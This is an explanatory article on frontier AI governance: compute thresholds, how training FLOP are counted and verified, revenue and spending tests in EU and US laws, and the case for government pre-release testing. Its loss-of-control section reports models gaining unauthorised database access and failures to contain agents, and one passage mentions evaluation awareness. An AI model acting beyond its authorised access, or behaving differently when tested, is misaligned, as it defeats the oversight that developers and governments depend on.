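# Technical governance of frontier AI: compute thresholds, evaluation requirements and government AI safety institutes

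## Frontier AI models and the tools for overseeing them

Technical governance of frontier AI is the part of AI policy based on what officials can measure or test, such as how much computing power was used to train a model, what the model can do under rigorous testing, and how well its safeguards work. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models about as capable as the best that exist at the time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering chemistry questions, whereas most earlier AI programs did one job. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model. Laws generally call these companies frontier developers, though they define the term differently.

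The line between frontier models and others is hard to draw because the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a study for the World Internet Conference (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no fixed amount of computing power. Lawmakers need a more definite test, because a company has to know in advance whether a duty applies to it. Many have therefore started from training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 at ten thousand times as much.

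### From training run to release

The standard account of how developers make these models is in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. They then pre-train the model, which at this point is a network of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights step by step as the model processes the data, and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

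A government can see a good deal at this stage because the data centres are huge and expensive, and very few firms make the chips. Officials can ask for notice of a planned run, count the FLOP and ask how the company protects the weights against theft. They cannot yet observe the model's capabilities, which matter most to them but often come to light only after training, and sometimes only after release. Belfield defends compute as a proxy for capabilities because the developer knows the figure before the model exists.

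In post-training, which follows pre-training, the developer refines the model with worked examples, human ratings of its answers and automatic rewards for correct results in mathematics or code. This stage generally needs less computing power than pre-training, but Bengio and colleagues found that improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training and from letting the finished model compute for longer before it answers. A count of FLOP at the end of pre-training therefore misses part of what makes a current model capable.

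Next, the developer builds the model into a product, adding filters that block harmful requests and often software that lets the model browse the web, run programs and keep notes. A model with such tools that pursues a goal over many steps, with little supervision, is an AI agent. Tests at this stage can cover both the model's skills and its safeguards, but the results depend on how much effort testers put into getting the model to perform well. A model that fails a hacking task in one attempt with no tools may pass it with tools, better instructions and more computing time. Testers use the term "elicitation" for this work of drawing out a model's full abilities.

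A company can use a model internally before releasing it to customers, and outsiders know little about such use. A test shortly before public release comes too late to affect that earlier use. Companies usually release models through a website or a paid API, which they control and can switch off. If a model is open-weight, however, anyone can download its parameters and run it, its safeguards are easier to remove, and nobody can recall it. The days before release are therefore the last point at which a bad test result can keep an open-weight model out of circulation.

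### The dangers

The tools aim mainly at three dangers. The best documented is help with cyberattacks. Models can find flaws in software and write code that exploits them. In one competition described by Bengio and colleagues, an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use AI in their operations. Defenders use the same skill to find and repair flaws, and Bengio and colleagues left open whether attackers or defenders gain more. Their evidence stops in December 2025, and models have since gone further. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of California's frontier law, reports that by November 2026 there were documented cases of models finding and exploiting previously unknown vulnerabilities.

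How much models help with biological or chemical weapons is harder to assess. Models can supply details about pathogens and laboratory instructions at an expert's level. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make such a weapon. According to Bengio and colleagues, it remains uncertain how much the need for materials and equipment still holds people back.

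Loss of control means AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of 2025 lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Events in 2026 have made the subject less remote. Singer and colleagues mention models that gained unauthorised access to external databases. LawAI, a legal research institute, and the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center held a panel on failures to contain AI agents, where LawAI's Mackenzie Arnold said the issues had gone from theoretical to urgent "in a matter of weeks". These incidents fall well short of loss of control, since people could still step in, but the systems did things their developers had not authorised.

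Instead of these three, Qiao and colleagues rank crime and other misuse, damage to the reliability of information, and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. They say the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood, but still recommend testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment wherever the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. This reflects what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma: acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed.

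### The tools

Governments and researchers have proposed eight main tools.

- A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin.
- Capability evaluations test what a model can do, for example in hacking or biology, and safeguard evaluations test how well its protections against misuse hold up.
- A safety framework is a developer's published document stating which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them.
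- An audit is a formal review, here by an outside body, of a developer's models or of whether the developer follows the rules and its own procedures.
- An incident report tells the authorities about a serious failure, misuse or near miss.
- Chip and cloud checks oblige the owners of large data centres to report their capacity and their biggest customers' jobs, so that nobody can carry out a frontier training run in secret.
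- Early government access lets officials carry out pre-release testing, that is, examine a model before it reaches the public.
- An emergency order restricts a model at short notice, even one already on the market.

Several of these measures can be mild or strict, and much of the political argument is about how far to go. Belfield describes how they could become stricter. A duty to notify the government of a training run could grow into a duty to submit a risk assessment, and later into a need for approval before the run starts. Companies that now describe their security might later have to meet a fixed standard. Reports on data centres could lead to inspections, or to a scheme in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips; a late response may mean the chip is being used for an undeclared training run. Sharing test results could end in what he calls release gate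 regulation, where a regulator decides whether the model may be released. Belfield assumes that progress will keep depending on very large training runs, and he concedes that his scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved sharply or if developers could spread training over many sites.

Adoption is uneven. Qiao and colleagues examined public information on 24 countries up to 31 August 2026 and found that most were relatively well equipped with institutions but weaker on evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Companies have been faster to write policies. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but found little evidence on how well such practices work in the real world.

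### From Bletchley to Washington, 2023 to 2026

International work on the subject took shape in November 2023, when the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The attending governments declared that particular risks arise at the frontier of AI and commissioned the scientific assessment that Bengio chairs. Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test models. The British one is now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

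A few days before the summit, President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025, according to the law firm Lewis Brisbois in *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), remained in place. NIST says it was re-established as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its official name changed again after the president made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026, but most of its published evaluations carry the name CAISI.

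The European Union regulates AI through binding law. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024, and duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. A code of practice explains how companies can meet those duties.

The United States has no comparable federal statute, so states have passed their own laws, including California's Senate Bill 53 in 2025. Singer and colleagues describe the bill's logic as "trust but verify": companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. The law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, so it is uncertain whether these laws will last.

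That same month the federal government reversed direction. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), invites developers to give agencies early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities and states that it creates no licensing requirement. Within two weeks the administration had barred foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called the ban chaotic. In practice the model was unavailable to the public until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the government had vetted. According to *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by the risk-intelligence firm RANE, OpenAI added that it did not think this process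 should become the long-term default.

Officials finished the testing framework in August but have not made it public, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Critics with quite different politics describe the outcome similarly. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls it a de facto licensing system, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it preapproval in all but name. The order's text does not support that description, but the two episodes in June do, because a developer that has seen a rival's product disappear has reason to treat an invitation as a requirement.

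Outside audits are the latest oversight tool. In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House that made four commitments without setting dates. In early December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

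### The four views and what divides them

There are four views on what should come next. The first is that the government should test the most dangerous models itself before release and, in stricter versions, be able to block a release. The second is that developers should do the testing but be required to publish their methods and report incidents, as they are in California. The third is that licensed auditors should do the checking. These are private bodies that the state approves, and US bills call them independent verification organizations. The fourth is that the government should not control releases. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that an administration that controls a company's access to revenue can extract concessions, including over what models may output.

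The choice among these oversight tools depends on four questions. Can training compute still be used to identify the models that matter, when so much capability now comes from later stages? What can an evaluation establish, given that some models show evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use? Can governments recruit and keep enough people who can do this work? When a test reveals something alarming, who decides what happens to the model, and by what rule?

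## Deciding who is covered: training compute or company size

Before lawmakers can require testing by officials, developers or licensed auditors, they have to decide whose models to cover. They can cover any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, or they can cover the large companies that build frontier models, regardless of how much compute any one model took. Most current laws combine the two approaches.

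### The case for compute as a first filter

Two papers make the main case for compute thresholds. Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) when both were at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, comes from LawAI and reaches much the same conclusions. Lennart Heim co-wrote both papers, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they had no author in common.

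The argument for using training compute starts from scaling laws, which researchers found by training models of many sizes. Models trained with more compute predict unseen text with less error, called the loss, and models with a lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models can do more damage if misused, and more people come to depend on them. A large training run is therefore a reason to examine a model more closely.

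Heim and Koessler concede that other measures track danger better than training compute does. An evaluation of hacking skill, for example, is a more direct sign of danger. But, as Belfield also argues, the developer knows the compute figure before the model exists, so a law can require strong protection for the weights from the first day of training. Compute is also hard to game. A developer might adjust a model's score on a particular benchmark without changing much else, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. And outsiders can check the figure with whoever supplied the chips, without seeing the developer's code or data.

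A compute threshold also spares small firms, because large training runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a final run costs about $7 million at 10²⁵ FLOP and about $70 million at 10²⁶, using rental prices they call optimistic. University laboratories and most start-ups never come close to spending $70 million on a run. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also presents this as a benefit for competition. The protection weakens over time, though, because the amount of computing a dollar buys has doubled about every 2.1 years for the chips used in machine learning. At that pace, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $9 million by 2030.

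Neither paper treats any number of FLOP as the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well hospitals or networks would cope. For these reasons, Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" and argue that the cruder the measure, the lighter the duties it should trigger. A developer whose model crosses the threshold should have to notify the government, evaluate the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. A few precautions, such as securing the weights, can start at the threshold, provided the developer may drop them if they prove unnecessary.

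Regulators in other fields also use thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration and only then studies the ecological risk. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out platforms with at least 45 million monthly EU users for closer assessment. Pistillo and colleagues likewise describe a compute threshold as a trigger for further scrutiny, "rather than an end in and of itself", and want a way to update it. They note that Microsoft suggested in 2023 that such a threshold might be the best option then available.

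This modest version of the proposal withstands much of the criticism. A filter is expected to catch some harmless models, so their presence above the threshold is not a good objection. Dangerous models below the threshold are a more serious problem, and they become more likely as developers get more of a model's ability from stages after pre-training.

### Two ways to count

The European Commission accepts two methods of estimating training compute, one based on the model's design and one on the hardware. Both appear in the annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act.

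The design-based method needs two numbers: how many parameters the model has, and how many tokens (words or pieces of words) it processed in training. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

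training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but well below the 10²⁶ in American laws. Meta would have needed about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ with the same number of parameters. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active parameters belong in the formula.

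The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. The share is called utilisation, and it stays well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, at 40% utilisation:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second

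10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The result is only as accurate as the utilisation figure. In Heim and Koessler's example, a single Nvidia A100 chip performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, but this assumes the full rated speed. At 40% utilisation it would perform about 7.5 × 10¹⁹. Heim and Koessler do not think such details are critical, because the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, and on that trend an error of a factor of two equals only six months of growth. That is reasonable for the policy as a whole, but an error of that size will matter a great deal to a company whose model is close to the threshold.

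### Which operations count

Deciding which operations to count toward total training compute is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe pre-training, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute. The largest addition they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, and recounting the compute for each version would be a heavy burden. Heim and Koessler accept that post-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would, but they want evaluators to detect such gains by testing the improved model.

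The 1% figure is out of date. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), reports that by July 2025 industry observers put post-training at 10 to 20% of a frontier model's training compute, and that many expected the share to rise. The practical objection to recounting compute for every version still holds.

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to count compute beyond the original training run. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) includes compute used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. The same wording appears in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), better known as SB 315, and in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act. The U.S. House of Representatives'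 *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill for federal oversight introduced in July, has nearly the same clause. A recital to the EU AI Act goes further and includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by another model).

Even these definitions leave gaps. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, and Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. They also ask how to count an experimental technique that used a lot of compute and improved nothing, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release, since its training might never legally end. They worry that states will answer these questions differently and that companies will choose whichever reading keeps them under the threshold. Officials would then have to spend scarce time auditing training practices, with no gain in safety.

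Companies that modify someone else's model need a separate rule. Many firms fine-tune open-weight models, and if each inherited the original developer's compute total, a small business could become a frontier developer after a few hours of fine-tuning. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes this threshold as a general presumption within a case-by-case assessment. The Commission predicts in its *General FAQ* that most fine-tuning will fall below it.

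For a model the size of Llama 3.1, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the original training compute, so a start-up that uses 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt it is well below the threshold. Some companies cannot find out how much compute the original model took. For them, the threshold for the most capable models is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025). The threshold also rises with the original model's training compute. A company could use almost 10²⁶ FLOP to modify a model that took 3 × 10²⁶ and still stay below a third, although the AI Act presumes systemic risk in a model trained from scratch with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

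California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost above $10 million. Senate Bill 53 sets no separate threshold for fine-tuning. It defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the definition of a frontier model. That seems to leave out a firm that lightly adapts another company's model, though the text could be clearer.

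### Checking a developer's figure

Outsiders could verify compute but mostly do not. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that none of the EU's rules, the 2023 US order or the British voluntary system had an independent technical means of checking what developers report. Ansari also rated 20 possible mechanisms by how close they are to use.

Billing records are the most readily available check on a developer's compute estimate. Cloud companies already log how many chips a customer used, of what type and for how long. An official could multiply those chip-hours by the chips' speed and compare the result with the developer's estimate. The 29-day run described above takes about 69 million chip-hours. Even at full rated speed, chips of that kind need about 28 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ operations, so a developer that used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold,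 whatever utilisation it claims. A higher total does not prove that the developer crossed it, because some of the chip-hours may have gone to serving customers or running failed experiments.

These records cover one provider at a time, so they miss the total when a developer divides its work among several clouds. They also miss chips that a developer owns and runs itself, and several of the biggest developers have their own data centres. Ansari discusses a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim that borrows from banking. Cloud companies would verify who their large customers are, keep a running total of each one's chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code. A customer could still avoid a warning by spreading its work across providers, unless those providers pooled their totals.

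Software can also recognise AI training from its pattern of power use and network traffic. It was 95% accurate across ten model designs in one set of experiments, but researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters provide less detail. They can reveal a large cluster, but a climate simulation may look much like a training run, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often this monitoring would raise false alarms.

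The most direct check on training compute would be a counter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 chips already contain counters for floating-point operations, but Nvidia designed them for debugging, and a determined owner could tamper with them through the firmware. Leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant version, and it would take another four years for enough chips to have it, so this check would not be available until the 2030s.

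The delay is a bigger obstacle for a treaty between rival states than for domestic law. Ansari thinks the existing counters could work for domestic regulation where cloud companies cooperate. A company that understated a frontier run would also need its engineers and cloud supplier to keep quiet. For the handful of well-known developers that American laws mainly address, billing records and the risk of a whistleblower probably provide most of the verification needed.

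### The case for covering companies

In a paper written before Ball joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose that a law should cover developers based on what they spend on AI research. The duties would then address everything risky the developer does. They accept that laws use proxies all the time, but they think training compute is a poor one and getting worse.

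They argue that much of that risk does not lie in any single model, so a rule based on the properties of models would miss it. A company might guard a powerful training method so carelessly that a foreign government steals it and builds its own models. It might fail to vet a new employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such failures.

Models can also be dangerous in combination. Dozens of small models, each below the compute threshold, can work together on a task. Or a developer may have a highly capable agent that lacks knowledge of dangerous biology and a weaker model that has it, so the risk appears only when the two interact. Similarly, if a developer uses a model internally to trade on the financial markets, the danger depends partly on the developer's staff and on the other systems connected to the model.

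Ball and Ramakrishnan liken AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. American law regulates drugs largely product by product, because a medicine already on the pharmacy shelf does not usually become more dangerous because of something its maker does later. It regulates banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can quickly make a sound product unsafe. The comparison to banks is persuasive for a model that a company runs on its own servers and keeps changing. An open-weight model is more like a drug, because the developer cannot alter or recall copies after release.

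They also argue against the obvious alternative of covering any model that shows a dangerous capability. Such a rule would cover a developer only if it looked for dangers and found one, so a developer could stay outside the law by never looking. The public currently depends on developers to look for these dangers.

Their sample clause covers any entity that spent more than $1 billion on frontier-type AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The clause could instead use a different sum, or count only spending on compute. In 2025 they estimated that five to ten American firms were at the frontier. The list of such firms changes more slowly than the models do, and legislators without technical training can follow it.

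Spending is also hard to measure. A company with many businesses would have to decide which salaries, chips and buildings belong to covered research. The sample clause also depends on whether the work aims at abilities comparable to human cognition, which lawyers could dispute. And a spending threshold excludes small firms by design, even one that finds a cheap way to build a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged the same gap in its own law, in findings that say smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

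Revenue is easier to establish, since companies already report it, and the three state laws use it to decide who is a large developer. But a laboratory can be rich without revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, was valued at $32 billion in 2025 with no product on the market. If such a company trained a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, California would treat it as a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would avoid the heavier duties.

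As first signed, New York's RAISE Act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, according to JD Supra's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety*. It would therefore have covered a company that spent that much but had too little revenue to meet California's test. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The two states now use the same test, but New York no longer covers such a company.

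The FRONTIER Act brings back a spending test but only partly closes the gap. Its middle tier, the "large frontier developer", covers companies with at least $1 billion of AI-related spending and more than $50 million of revenue over the same 36 months. The revenue threshold is far below California's $500 million in a single year, so the tier includes companies that have barely begun to sell. A laboratory with no revenue still falls outside it, even if it spends $20 billion. A test requiring either the spending or the revenue, which Ball and Ramakrishnan mention as an option, would cover that laboratory.

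### The legal tests compared

| Law | Compute test | Company test | Other ways in or out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Above 10²⁶; above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Separate reporting for computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second | No longer in force; President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
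| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵, the law presumes systemic risk | None | The Commission can designate models below the line; a provider can contest the presumption | In force; the Commission gained enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶, fine-tuning included | Large: revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
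| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same as California | None | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act: frontier developer | Above 10²⁶, fine-tuning included | None | Officials may raise the line but not lower it | Bill, introduced in July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act: large | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Officials may raise the sums but not lower them | Same bill |
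| FRONTIER Act: very large | Same | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Officials may raise the sums but not lower them | Same bill |

In all the company tests, a developer's figures include those of its affiliates, so splitting off a subsidiary does not help.

The EU's test is the closest to the filter that Heim and Koessler describe. A model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The European Commission treats this as an indication and still looks at what the model does, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech is not general-purpose. A general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds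 in new regulatory guidelines* reports that the two weeks can start before training, once the provider expects a planned run to exceed that threshold. The provider may then try to show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, on grounds such as its benchmark scores or number of users.

The American state laws have neither of these corrections. A model above 10²⁶ is a frontier model even if it turns out mediocre, and officials cannot add a dangerous one that took 9 × 10²⁵. In return, developers get certainty, and because the threshold is ten times higher, it affects fewer of them, though that may not last. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado, 2026) cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI of roughly 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As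 that happens, the revenue test will increasingly decide which developers carry the heavier duties.

Being based elsewhere does little to exempt a developer. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, interprets the three state laws as covering any developer whose models people in those states can use. The EU Act instead applies to developers that place a model on the EU market, and its definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before then.

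Each of these thresholds will need to change at some point, but it is not obvious whether they should go up or down. Heim and Koessler point out that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. There are also two reasons to raise one: cheaper chips bring smaller companies over it, and experience may show that models just above it are harmless. The FRONTIER Act allows only increases. If a new training method produced dangerous models with a tenth of the compute, the responsible official could not lower the threshold until Congress changed the law.

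California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes. It has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law applies to it, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Revenue is simple, but a start-up planning a training run may not know what it will earn next year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his 2024 veto, recommended being ready to replace the measure as well as the threshold number.

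The European Commission can change its threshold without new legislation but has been slow to do so. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update but that the Commission had not committed to one.

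### One company under every test

A hypothetical start-up called Heron rents its chips and sells access to a single model in Europe and across the United States. The model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 30 trillion tokens, so pre-training took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning added 2 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.1 × 10²⁶. Heron earned $5 million, $15 million and $40 million in its first three years. It spent $4 billion on developing AI over those three years, half of it in the third. Of the $4 billion, $150 million went on compute for this model.

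Under the 2023 US order, the answer would have depended on how officials counted compute. The order covered any model "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10²⁶ operations, and it is unclear from that wording whether compute used for reinforcement learning counts. If officials had counted only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler recommend, Heron would not have had to report anything about the model.

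The EU rules clearly cover Heron, because its training compute is eleven times the threshold and its small revenue makes no difference. It had to notify the Commission once it knew the run would pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Its best chance of relief is to show that its model is well behind the leading ones.

California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning, so Heron is a frontier developer there. Its revenue last year was $40 million, too little to make it a large frontier developer, so only the lighter duties apply. The same will be true in Illinois and New York in January. Heron would have been a large developer under New York's original test because it spent more than $100 million on compute.

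The FRONTIER Act would place Heron in the middle tier, far below the top one. Its revenue over 36 months is $60 million, just over the minimum, and its spending is four times what the bill requires. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause would also cover Heron, and would have done so before the model existed, because the company planned to spend more than $1 billion in the year.

If Heron had sold nothing, its position in Europe and in the three states would not change, but it would drop to the lowest tier under the FRONTIER Act, despite having the same model and spending the same $4 billion. If it had instead stopped its reinforcement learning halfway, its total training compute would be exactly 10²⁶. Every American compute test in the table requires more than that, so only the EU's test and a spending rule like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would still cover Heron.

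## The case for government testing before release

Compute and spending thresholds determine which developers a law covers, but not who should test their models. Some people argue that government officials should do so before release. They disagree about how much power the officials need. Under voluntary early access, a developer may offer its model to the government for testing and can release it whatever the results. Under mandatory testing without a veto, the developer must submit the model but still decides whether to release it. Under approval regulation, which works like the licensing of medicines, the developer cannot release the model until the government approves it.

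### Why officials rather than developers

Some dangers are hard to judge without secret information. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for a federal law, points out that the US government has classified intelligence, secure computers, and specialists in defence against cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear attack, and that no company can replicate these. For instance, a tester can't know whether a model's instructions for a nuclear device would work without facts that the state rightly keeps secret.

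In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a clause-by-clause commentary on OpenAI's text for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) takes this as a reason for the government to run the tests itself. But she adds that the government lacks access to the models, up-to-date methods and people with experience at the leading companies, all of which a tester needs. The secret knowledge is also scattered across agencies, and most of the clearances and data-sharing arrangements needed to get it to the testers do not yet exist.

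Developers also have a financial interest in the test results, because a company that finds a serious danger in its new model faces delay and lost sales while its competitors carry on. Anthropic (2026) writes in its proposed framework for federal law that "self-assessment is not enough" and warns that companies may shop around for the most lenient outside evaluator. Government testers earn nothing from a release, but they are not wholly disinterested. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a presidential memorandum from June that tells the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff, and an agency that wants to use a model may judge it less strictly.

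The third argument is that some releases cannot be undone. Governments have usually built safety agencies after a disaster. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, cite the Federal Aviation Administration, which Congress created after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. They think waiting for a comparable AI disaster before acting could be too late. Khan similarly argues that holding a developer liable after a biological attack does not reverse the attack. The argument is strongest for open-weight models, because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Users may still do a great deal of harm before it does so, for example by breaking into a hospital network.

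Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants more than disclosure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he says that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a detailed law would probably have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. He changed his mind after Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which he says found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

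It is odd for companies to ask the state to test their own products. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. Khan also worries that compulsory tests could burden start-ups just as they reach the frontier. These concerns are a good reason to look closely at who pays for the tests and where the threshold lies, but they do not show that the tests are useless. Demand for testing also comes from outside the industry. In May 2026, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of President Trump, most of them deeply suspicious of Silicon Valley, urged him to make testing mandatory.

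### Voluntary access under Executive Order 14409

President Trump chose the mildest version and nearly did not sign it. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the White House cancelled a signing ceremony in May about three hours before it was due to start. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning, reportedly concerned that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime. The order Trump signed on 2 June gives the government up to 30 days with a model, compared with 90 in a leaked draft.

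Most of the order concerns defending the government's own networks, but Section 3 of the Federal Register text deals with frontier models. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up a benchmark and an access framework.

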